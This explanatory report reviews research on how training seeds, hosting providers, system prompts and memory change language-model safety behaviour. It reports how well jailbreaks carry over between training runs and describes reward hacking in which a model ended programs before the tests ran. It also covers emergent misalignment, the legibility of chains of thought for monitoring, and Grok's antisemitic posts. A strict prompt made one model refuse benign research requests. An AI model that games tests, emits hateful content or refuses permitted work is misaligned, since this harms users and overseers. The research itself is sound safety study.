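If a model's starting weights and the order of its training data determined its weaknesses, a developer could reproduce those weaknesses by training again with the same seed. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, code and data, starting from bit-identical weights, and gave each version four post-trainings.

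Models from the three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average. On the same data set, runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814 and twins at 0.985, so sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. In two further runs, the group copied only the starting weights or only the data order from the original, and neither had a detectable effect.

The two reruns also used the same kind of GPU and the same software, yet they correlated at only 0.851. The remaining difference is that GPU calculations are nondeterministic, which leads to rounding errors. These affect one reply at a time when a model is being served, but each training step starts from the weights the last step produced, so a tiny early error can grow until the two runs have quite different weights.

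A developer who loses a checkpoint therefore cannot count on recreating its behaviour from the data, code and seed. Bitwise deterministic training would avoid the problem, but Chang and colleagues did not test it. They also reran only one seed on one data set, and their intervals account for variation between prompts but not between models.

### What carries over to another run

Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do, normally work on one checkpoint. The table shows how well their findings would carry over to another model in the experiment.

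| Finding on the first model | Twin | New pretraining run, same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of its 322 most effective prompts, relative to the first model | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| A prompt that works at least 90% of the time also does so on the second model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| The best of 91 templates is also the best on the second model | 67% | 27% | Not reported |
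| A template's lead of 10–20 points over another is reversed | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

An attacker loses little when the developer retrains the model, because the most effective prompts still work about 93% as often. The ranking of attacks is much less stable. If one template beats another by 10 to 20 points on one checkpoint, the order reverses on another run about a quarter of the time. Even a lead of more than 20 points reverses in 8.9% of cases, compared with 0.05% for twins.

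The 27% figure makes attacks seem less portable than they are. Several templates may be almost equally strong, and Chang and colleagues measured each with only 5 to 24 prompts, so a small change can make a different one rank first. Even twins have different best templates a third of the time. The second row has a similar problem, because with 20 replies a borderline prompt can fall on either side of the 90% mark.

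### Seeds in fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a finished model on their own examples, and each fine-tuning run has a training seed too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of about 14,600 harmless questions and answers. They repeated each run with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and sent every saved model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The most extreme case was Llama after four passes through a data set called Dolly, where the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

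Some of this range comes from random sampling, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. Five identical models could easily differ by four or five points on 440 requests. This range is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so the seed's real effect is probably smaller than nine points.

Fine-tuning itself had a larger effect than the seed. All the fine-tuned models were substantially more harmful than the originals, so a single run would have been enough to show that harmless data can weaken refusals. Smaller effects needed more than one run to establish. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped, so a researcher with one seed might have found the opposite.

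The training content mattered too. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own answers to the same questions, fine-tuning did much less damage.

Seeds can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to control its refusals, using three methods and two seeds. The rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between the seeds, but the rate of refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark differed by up to 8.0 points. More seeds would probably show a wider range.

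### Emergent misalignment and reinforcement learning

A model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably it appears. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points worse the insecure-code models scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

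| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds. Three more showed it with one seed, and the other seven didn't show it with either. These counts somewhat exaggerate the role of the seed, because Llama's 0.99 with the first seed is not significant while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 is, and all five models moved in the same direction both times. The second seed had the larger effect in all five. This would happen by chance one time in 16, but the second seed may also have put the examples in an order that does more harm.

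The seed also affected how early the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early, because models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe point was step 24 of 40 with the first seed but step 12 with the second. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24, based on the first, would have stopped too late.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, since the model generates its own training examples by random sampling. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded the model for cheating. One way to cheat was to end the program before the tests ran. In some runs the model never learned to do this, and it did not become more misaligned. In the five runs of the main comparison where it did learn this, its combined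 misalignment score ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale of 0 to 1.

In four other runs, the model first trained on documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. Jose and Stastny tested whether the documents would prevent the wider misalignment, but the scores were higher, from 0.37 to 0.55. The two ranges do not overlap, so the documents probably did make the model worse. But a researcher with one run of each kind could have measured a difference anywhere between 0.01 and 0.30.

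Other groups have had trouble reproducing the effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute in which models consistently learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some runs. Misalignment scores reached about 4–12% in the highest-scoring cases and varied widely between seeds. The post's own experiments produced no emergent misalignment. Differences in the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that measured rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and cut-off. They also find that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

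The skill that training rewards can be much more stable. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights to carry out machine-learning tasks, and three reinforcement-learning seeds gave success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%. *Why2Speak* (2026) found much more variation in a measure of whether a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning. When the reward was for accuracy alone, its three seeds gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Underspecification would lead to this pattern, because the reward keeps accuracy high in every run but does not control how the model uses its reasoning.

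### Differences that appear only after more training

Two checkpoints can also pass the same tests and then react differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. The copies therefore differ in their most recent pretraining data, not just in the seed. All six then received the same instruction training, including examples of refusals, and scored within about one point of each other on refusals, capability and following instructions.

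The next stage trained the models to write the kind of reply another AI model had rated highly. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had last read ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy that had last read text about safety. Repeating the later stages with three seeds changed these averages by less than a point.

The difference was larger with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both copies learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell 16.9 points and the safety-text copy's fell 6.1. Neither kind of training was meant to affect refusals, so a developer who checked only the arithmetic would not have noticed these drops.

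The safety text had to come last in training, because most of the protection disappeared when Lu and colleagues followed it with another 500 million tokens of web text. Judging the protection by refusals alone would also overstate its usefulness. The copy trained on safety text refused more harmless requests too, and the two copies' replies differed little in harmfulness when scored by a separate classifier.

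The effect shrinks as pretraining gets longer. With the same 500 million tokens of added text, the protection fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. By then, the added text was about 0.01% of the total. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a final 1%, which would be 40 billion tokens in a run that long, would still matter.

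### Limits of scale

The largest models in Chang and colleagues' experiment had 1 billion weights and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens. The gap between twins and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. It may shrink in larger models, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gap hardly changed when the group replaced most of the safety training data with other public data, so it does not depend on one particular set of examples.

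A larger test would be expensive. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, at about 15,000 GPU-hours each. Only a company that pretrains its own frontier models could run the test at that size, and it would have to pay for at least one extra full run.

Chang and colleagues' models probably differ most from commercial models in their post-training, which included no reinforcement learning and varied between seeds only in the order of the examples. The correlation between twins may therefore be lower than 0.984 for models with longer post-training that includes reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's runs all started from the same model and still ended with clearly different misalignment scores.

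### Shared weaknesses among copies

All copies of one checkpoint have the same weaknesses. If a jailbreak works 90% of the time on one server, it works about 90% of the time on every other server running the same deployment. Random sampling will produce an occasional refusal, but the attacker can try again.

A second copy of a model is therefore a poor safeguard. Suppose an application answers a request only if two models both accept it, and 10% of jailbreak prompts reliably work on each model. If the models' weaknesses were independent, 1% of the prompts would work on both. With two copies of the same checkpoint, the figure is 10%. With two separate pretraining runs, it would be about 6%, if 60.9% of reliable jailbreaks carry over as they did in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Using different training data would barely lower the figure further.

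A retrained model needs new tests as well as the old ones. Old jailbreaks are a good place to start, because most will still work. But if the old and new models have the same number of reliable jailbreaks, about 39 out of every 100 on the new model would not have been reliable on the old one. A red team that only repeats its old list could miss many of these. If a developer keeps the pretrained model and repeats only the post-training, on the same data, the old list should cover more of the new model's weaknesses.

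## Do different hosts of one open-weight model deliver the same behaviour?

Most hosts of an open-weight model score close to a reference deployment on tests of ability, but a few score between a fifth and a third lower. Less is known about safety behaviour, because the main survey of hosts does not test refusals. One published safety finding about a model largely disappeared when another researcher repeated the experiment with a different host.

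### What a host can change

A host can compress the weights or the KV cache, use its own version of the chat template, and fill in any sampling settings that the customer leaves out. Other choices matter mainly for reasoning models and agents:

- An output limit caps the number of tokens in a reply, including the model's reasoning.
- A context limit caps how much text the endpoint can handle at once. Hosts of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, set limits from 164,000 to 1 million tokens.
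- A reasoning-effort setting tells the model how long to think before it answers. The customer may ask for high effort, but the host's software has to pass this on to the model.
- A tool-call parser converts the model's text into a request to another program. To look up the weather in Paris, a model writes the name of a weather tool and the word "Paris" in a fixed format. If the parser expects a different format, the customer's software receives a broken request or none, even though the model wrote the right thing.

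When Artificial Analysis set up its own copy of Meta's Muse Spark Open, it had to patch a bug in SGLang's tool-call parser.

### How the Endpoint Accuracy Index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August. The company runs three tests on each commercial endpoint and on its own reference deployment, which uses the official weights at the developer's recommended precision. The table shows the current version of the index, from November 2026.

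| Test | What the model has to do | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Call tools correctly | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Answer very hard academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reason over documents of about 100,000 tokens | 25 | 25 |

For each test, the company divides the endpoint's average accuracy by the reference's, and the index is the mean of the three results. At the launch, for example, the reference for gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on the tool-calling test and some endpoints scored 22%, which is 59% of the reference. An endpoint that did this badly on tool calls but matched the reference on the other two tests would score 86% on the index.

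Each score has a 95% confidence interval based on how much the results vary between repeats. If n repeats have a standard deviation of s, the interval for one test extends t × s/√n on either side of the average, where t comes from Student's t-distribution. The interval extends 2.5s each way with three repeats (t = 4.30) and 0.4s with 25 repeats (t = 2.06). The company combines the intervals for the three tests, adds the uncertainty in the reference's score, and counts an endpoint as different only if the final interval excludes 100%.

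Every repeat uses the same 25 questions, so the interval shows how much the score might change if the company ran the test again, but not how the endpoint would do on other questions. That is a significant limitation for a test with so few questions.

The index probably understates the differences that ordinary customers see. Artificial Analysis sends every endpoint the same temperature, requests the highest reasoning mode available and allows replies as long as the endpoint permits. Customers who don't choose these settings get each host's defaults, which may differ.

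### Scores for three models

The table summarizes Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and the company's matching listings for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3.

| Model | Endpoints scored | 95% or more | 80–94% | Below 80% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 25 | 22 | 0 | 3 | 67–99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 78–104% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 95–101% |

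Of the 51 endpoints, 43 score at least 95% of the reference. A score of 96% can reflect a small real loss or random variation, depending on its interval, but chance is unlikely to explain scores as low as 67% or 73%.

All the endpoints for a model are compared with one reference, so any error in the reference's score affects them all. None of the 25 endpoints for GLM-5.3 reached 100% of the reference score. Either every host loses a little accuracy or the reference run scored slightly high by chance. In an earlier listing for DeepSeek V4 Pro, six of nine endpoints scored above 100%, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 107%. Artificial Analysis reported at the launch that most of that model's endpoints were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

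The reference is only one possible deployment. For GLM-5.3, Artificial Analysis stores the KV cache at 8 bits, a kind of compression that can weaken refusals in some models. A score of 100% means that an endpoint is as accurate as this reference deployment, which may differ from the one the developer used for its safety tests.

Short replies are the clearest sign of a bad endpoint. For GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring endpoints produced about half as many tokens as the reference. Output limits often cut GLM-5.2 off while it was still reasoning, and the endpoints with the strictest limits scored at most half as high as the reference on the hard academic questions. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested effort, and some had context limits too short for the long documents.

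Neither advertised precision nor price is a good guide to an endpoint's score. In the company's GLM-5.2 listing, Nebius and DeepInfra both offered the model in FP4, a 4-bit format, but Nebius scored 100% and DeepInfra 73%. Supernova's two FP4 endpoints for GLM-5.3 both scored 99%, although the reference uses 8-bit weights. The lowest-scoring GLM-5.3 endpoint was the most expensive, at $34.52 per task on the company's standard tests, while the cheapest cost $0.45 and scored 96%.

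### Changes since 2025

Many differences between hosts come from faults that the hosts can fix. Artificial Analysis first compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, days after the model's release, by running a mathematics exam 32 times on each of eleven hosts. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, Microsoft Azure had 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, had 36.7% (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

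Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed the problem, and by 20 August Azure's score had risen to 93.3%. Amazon scored 80.0% in the same update but now has the highest gpt-oss-120b score on the index, at 104%. Google Vertex scored 83.3% then and now has the lowest, at 78%. The index uses different tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the August ones, but the order of the hosts has changed.

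Small changes in the index are harder to interpret. Of the 12 hosts with scores in both an earlier gpt-oss-120b listing and the current one, 11 now score one to six points higher. The hosts are unlikely to have all improved at the same time. Between the two listings, Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two long-document questions and updated the model that marks them, so these changes may account for much of the rise.

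### Requests that go to several hosts

A customer of a routing service such as OpenRouter can get replies from several hosts in one experiment. Higton and colleagues measured how much this matters when sorting sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, a common task in social science. They classified each sentence 100 times with eight open-weight models, using 33 hosts through OpenRouter and five model configurations on their own hardware, which produced about a million labels.

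Between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time, depending on the model. On the group's own hardware, the labels were fully reproducible at temperature zero.

Agreement in all 100 attempts is a strict standard. If a sentence gets an unusual label only 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 labels will differ from the rest. So the 26% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the labels were unreliable.

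For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within hosts, so choosing a single host would not have made the labels reproducible. Changes in batching are a likely cause.

Hosts can still differ a good deal when most of the variance is within them. Suppose one host labels a sentence "left-wing" 90% of the time, another does so 70% of the time, and each handles half of the requests. A yes-or-no label with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first host and 0.21 for the second, an average of 0.15. For all the labels together, p is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. So 94% of the variance lies within the hosts, even though their rates differ by 20 percentage points. A difference that large in refusal rates would matter to anyone who relied on the refusals.

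Routing can also bias an experiment. If a researcher tests a model on Monday and retests it with a new safety instruction on Tuesday, the service may have moved some requests to another host in the meantime. Any difference between the two days' results will seem to come from the instruction, and more repetitions won't remove this error.

### How routing services choose among hosts

OpenRouter has tried to steer some requests to better hosts. According to *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), the company checks whether each tool call that passes through its service is valid JSON (a standard data format), names a tool the customer offered, and has contents that follow that tool's rules. To make the comparison fairer, the company gives its largest customers less weight and compares the same application on different hosts.

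Tool calls varied between hosts much more than ordinary benchmark scores did, both in how often models made them and in how often they were correct. In October 2025, OpenRouter introduced Exacto, a set of endpoints for five models. Exacto sends requests only to hosts that rank near the top for correct tool calls, make a normal number of them, and are not often blocked by customers.

OpenRouter's checks can detect a malformed tool call but not a well-formed call to the wrong tool. Clark also cautions against treating Exacto as a judgement of a host's general quality. OpenRouter makes its money by selling access to these hosts, and it published only samples of the data.

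Clark does not believe that any of OpenRouter's hosts has deliberately lowered a model's quality, and attributes the problems to the difficulty of running models at scale. Artificial Analysis, however, says that hosts trade accuracy for speed and lower costs, and sometimes make mistakes. Test scores can't distinguish these explanations, because a bug and a deliberate trade-off can produce the same low score.

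The measurement study by Li and colleagues, published in May 2026, compared hosts' prices, speed, context limits and supported request formats. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own price, but the other features varied much more. Of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported each tested model through OpenAI's request format, but only 3.6 through Anthropic's. Fewer than 0.3% of replies were slow at some hosts, compared with nearly 5% at others. Several models began their replies sooner at the end of the study than in the first week after a host listed them.

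The most relevant finding for safety testers is that some hosts reported success when a request had failed, and returned an empty reply or an error message in place of the model's answer. A program that counts every reply without harmful content as safe would count these failures as safe behaviour. This could distort results considerably, since failures are common at some endpoints. Artificial Analysis recorded errors, rate limits or timeouts for 31.6% of its requests to DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint, while several other hosts had none.

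Li and colleagues also estimated that choosing a host for each request reduced the cost of about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with official prices. They did not check whether the cheaper replies were as good, and several of the researchers work for the routing service that supplied the data.

### A safety finding that depended on the host

Safety researchers hope to catch bad intentions by reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, which works only if the text is legible. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Arun Jose tested 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and two others often lapsed into random words and nonsense before giving a coherent final answer. When Jose cut the reasoning off where it became hard to read, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that models could use reasoning that people cannot follow.

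In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist (2026) suspected that a badly configured host had produced the illegible text. Jose had used OpenRouter, and the text resembled output that nostalgebraist had seen from faulty R1 installations. Jose replied that some hosts did return legible reasoning, but that OpenRouter labelled those hosts as serving quantized copies. When he filtered them out, the illegible text remained.

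To settle the matter, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code. In the original experiment, R1 answered 100 science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored the legibility of its reasoning. Jose's configuration allowed two hosts, but the logs showed that every request had gone to one of them, Targon.

By the time of the rerun, neither host offered R1 through OpenRouter, so nostalgebraist first used Azure and Novita, the two hosts that did. Many of Azure's replies had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, so nostalgebraist repeated the test with Novita alone. Higher scores in the first row mean less legible reasoning.

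| | Targon (original data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Replies scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No reply from Novita scored above 5. The few that scored 5 were verbose or full of chemical notation, with none of the gibberish seen in the Targon data. The paper reports that 29.4% of replies scored above 7, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from Jose's published data. The difference between the hosts is very large with either number.

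As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both served R1 in the same 8-bit format, so the quantization label could not explain the difference between them. The accuracy results suggest that Targon's copy was the faulty one. On questions where Targon's reasoning had been highly illegible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Targon, because nostalgebraist selected the questions on which its output was worst. Neither host could be compared with an official deployment, since DeepSeek no longer offered R1.

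Jose found the rerun convincing. In a comment on the post, he wrote that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He said he should have tested the hosts' abilities to find out which was serving the model properly, instead of trusting OpenRouter's labels.

Jose gave up only part of his argument. He still thought illegible reasoning might help a model reach an answer, even if legible reasoning would help it more, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested this. Jose also thought his results for Qwen's model depended less on the host, though he was not confident of it.

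### Accuracy scores as a guide to safety

An accuracy test alone might not have exposed the problem with Targon. Its share of correct answers was about 90% of Novita's, which is no worse than several gpt-oss-120b hosts score on the Endpoint Accuracy Index. But a fifth of its reasoning was close to unreadable, so a researcher who wanted to monitor it would have had a much bigger problem than the score suggested.

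The index contains no harmful requests, so it cannot show whether a host's copy refuses them. A high score does make some faults less likely, because an endpoint with a broken template or a very low output limit would probably do badly on at least one of the three tests. But compressed copies can keep their general abilities while their refusals change, and switching engines can make a model easier or harder to jailbreak. A host may also add a safety filter that blocks harmful requests without affecting mathematics or tool calls. Measuring these differences would require sending the same harmful requests to each host and to a reference deployment.

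### Faults in first-party services

Users of the developer's own service know who is running the model, but the service can still have faults. In September 2025, Anthropic published a report on three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's replies at various times in August and early September, while the weights stayed the same.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version with a context window of 1 million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the original request, so some customers repeatedly got bad replies while others saw nothing unusual.

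The other two faults affected the choice of the next token. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in replies to English questions. The third fault, a compiler bug, disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations, which made it hard to reproduce.

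Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and that its own evaluations had missed the problems customers were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may hardly change. The overlapping faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and the company at first had trouble connecting the complaints to a cause. Anthropic did not report whether refusal rates changed. If someone had run a safety test of Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, about one request in six would have gone to a misconfigured deployment, and the tester could not have known which ones.

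## How far can the system prompt change behaviour when the weights stay fixed?

A new system prompt can leave a model's refusal rate unchanged or raise it by more than 80 percentage points, depending on the prompt and the model. In a comparison of 13 models, system prompts mostly changed how often the models refused overall and had little effect on how well the models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Stored memories and agent software also add text to the model's input, and both can change its behaviour after launch.

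### How the system prompt enters the input

Developers write system prompts for their own apps. Microsoft's 2023 chatbot Sydney, for example, had instructions to keep its answers short and not to reproduce song lyrics, according to 404 Media. Business customers write system prompts for products built on someone else's model, and hosts can insert default text through the chat template.

Most services accept the system prompt separately from the user's message. When Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models, they used a dedicated field for Anthropic's and Amazon's interfaces and a message labelled "system" for OpenRouter. The model still receives everything as one input. For an agent with memory and tools, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, write this input as

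x = [S ‖ M ‖ T ‖ q]

where S is the system prompt, M the stored memories, T the description of the tools, q the user's request, and ‖ means "joined to".

The logits for every token of the reply depend on this whole string, so a change to S can shift all of them. In the earlier example, "Sorry" led "Sure" by two logits and the model refused 88% of the time. If a different system prompt puts "Sorry" one logit behind, the model refuses 27% of the time. This change affects every request in the same direction, so unlike rounding noise, it does not average out over many replies.

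*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues from earlier research that the prompt can also change how a model interprets its task. A model told to check the user's intent when it is unclear may ask a question where it would otherwise have answered or refused.

### More refusals without better judgement

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sent the same requests to 13 models under 72 system prompts and with no system prompt. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail with three wordings at each level. Ten models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under each prompt. To save money, the researchers used only 28 to 30 requests per model in the refusal analysis for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini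 3.1 Pro.

A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognizing them, or it may simply be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A high d′ means the model refuses unsafe requests much more often than safe ones, and a low c means it refuses readily.

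The average c fell from 0.553 under prompts that put answering first to 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and c fell in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is about average, this change raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. d′ changed much less, for example from 2.46 under the answering prompts to 2.25 under prompts that asked for sufficient evidence. More detailed prompts also lowered c without clearly changing d′.

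Among the ten models tested in full, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. A new system prompt might therefore swap two models ranked next to each other by d′, but it would probably not reorder the whole list.

A small Llama model labelled the replies, and its labels matched a human's on only 69% of 105 sampled replies. It did better on refusals, matching 18 of the 21 the human identified. The sample came entirely from the three commercial models, so it is weaker evidence about the labels for the other ten.

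### Larger shifts from a strict prompt

None of Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts was extreme. Weidener and colleagues included a much stricter one in a smaller test, with 36 requests about protein design. A third of the requests were benign, and the rest involved pathogens or toxins. Five models received each request five times under four conditions. The table shows how often they refused.

| Model | No system prompt | Model is a senior researcher | User is an approved researcher | Decline anything risky; "when in doubt, refuse" |
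|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

The strict prompt moved Nova Pro from joint last to second place, ahead of Sonnet 4.6, but it also blocked harmless research. Nova Pro refused 86.7% of all requests, so even if it refused every riskier one, it also refused at least 60% of the benign ones.

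The Claude models' behaviour barely changed, but this is weak evidence about their weights. Most of their refusals were notices from a content filter in Anthropic's service, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the stability to that filter. Without it, the same weights might respond to a strict prompt much as the other models did. In the one visible shift, Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly refused more of the benign requests when the prompt vouched for the user, 62% compared with 42%. That comparison used 12 requests, so the difference could be chance.

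The result for DeepSeek R1 is doubtful. One of the three judge models often labelled long technical answers as non-responses, so Weidener and colleagues decided after the test not to count that label as a refusal. Counting it would put R1's refusal rate at 93.3% with no system prompt and 77.2% under the strict one, reversing the direction of the change. The increases for Nova Pro and Mistral appear under both definitions of refusal.

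### Harmless rewording

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three versions of each prompt, giving the same instruction in different words. They combined the results, so their analysis cannot show how much the wording mattered.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested rewording directly, though on a different task. Two models played participants in psychological studies. Their scores varied by 1.3 to 13.3 points across three prompts that gave the same information with different phrasing and layout, and by 3.2 to 24.4 points across four prompt designs that differed in more than wording. Design had a larger effect than wording in all four comparisons.

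Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on such a short exam. Neither test involved refusals, so it is unclear how far a harmless rewording can shift a model's safety behaviour.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

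According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the bot added a set of old instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and xAI switched the bot off that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that its other services using Grok models were unaffected.

To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions, compared the results, and blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to prioritise matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over replying responsibly or refusing.

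xAI deleted the instructions and reworked the surrounding code. It then simulated the threads that had set Grok off to check that the problem was gone, and added monitoring and further checks before release. It also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. Willison noticed that the first of the three lines was missing from the system prompt history xAI had already published. This fits the claim that old code had added the line, but it also means that anyone relying on the published prompts would have been wrong about what Grok was running.

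xAI had also made a deliberate change shortly before. Its new public instructions included one to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", Fortune (2025) reported, and another not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, argues that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed too. xAI's explanation does not discuss the deliberate edit and gives no figures from its tests. Its account and Czopek's are compatible, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread can only bring out replies that the weights make possible. The same lines might have made another model merely rude.

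In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt.

A New York Times test, described by The Decoder, gives a rough idea of how far xAI's edits moved Grok overall. By 11 July, Grok's answers had shifted to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly through simple prompt changes. Its answers on subjects such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

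### Drift through stored memory

Two identical deployments can start to behave differently as people use them. Many assistants save notes about earlier tasks and add them to later inputs, so each copy soon has different text in its context.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how memory affects safety by giving agents growing amounts of harmless history and testing them on the same requests at each stage. They ran every request with and without memory, and counted a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory. In one case, a memory system had summarized two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 as a range. The assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

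In two simulated office jobs, the violation rate on test requests reached about 30–50% with memory systems that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with one that favours recent material.

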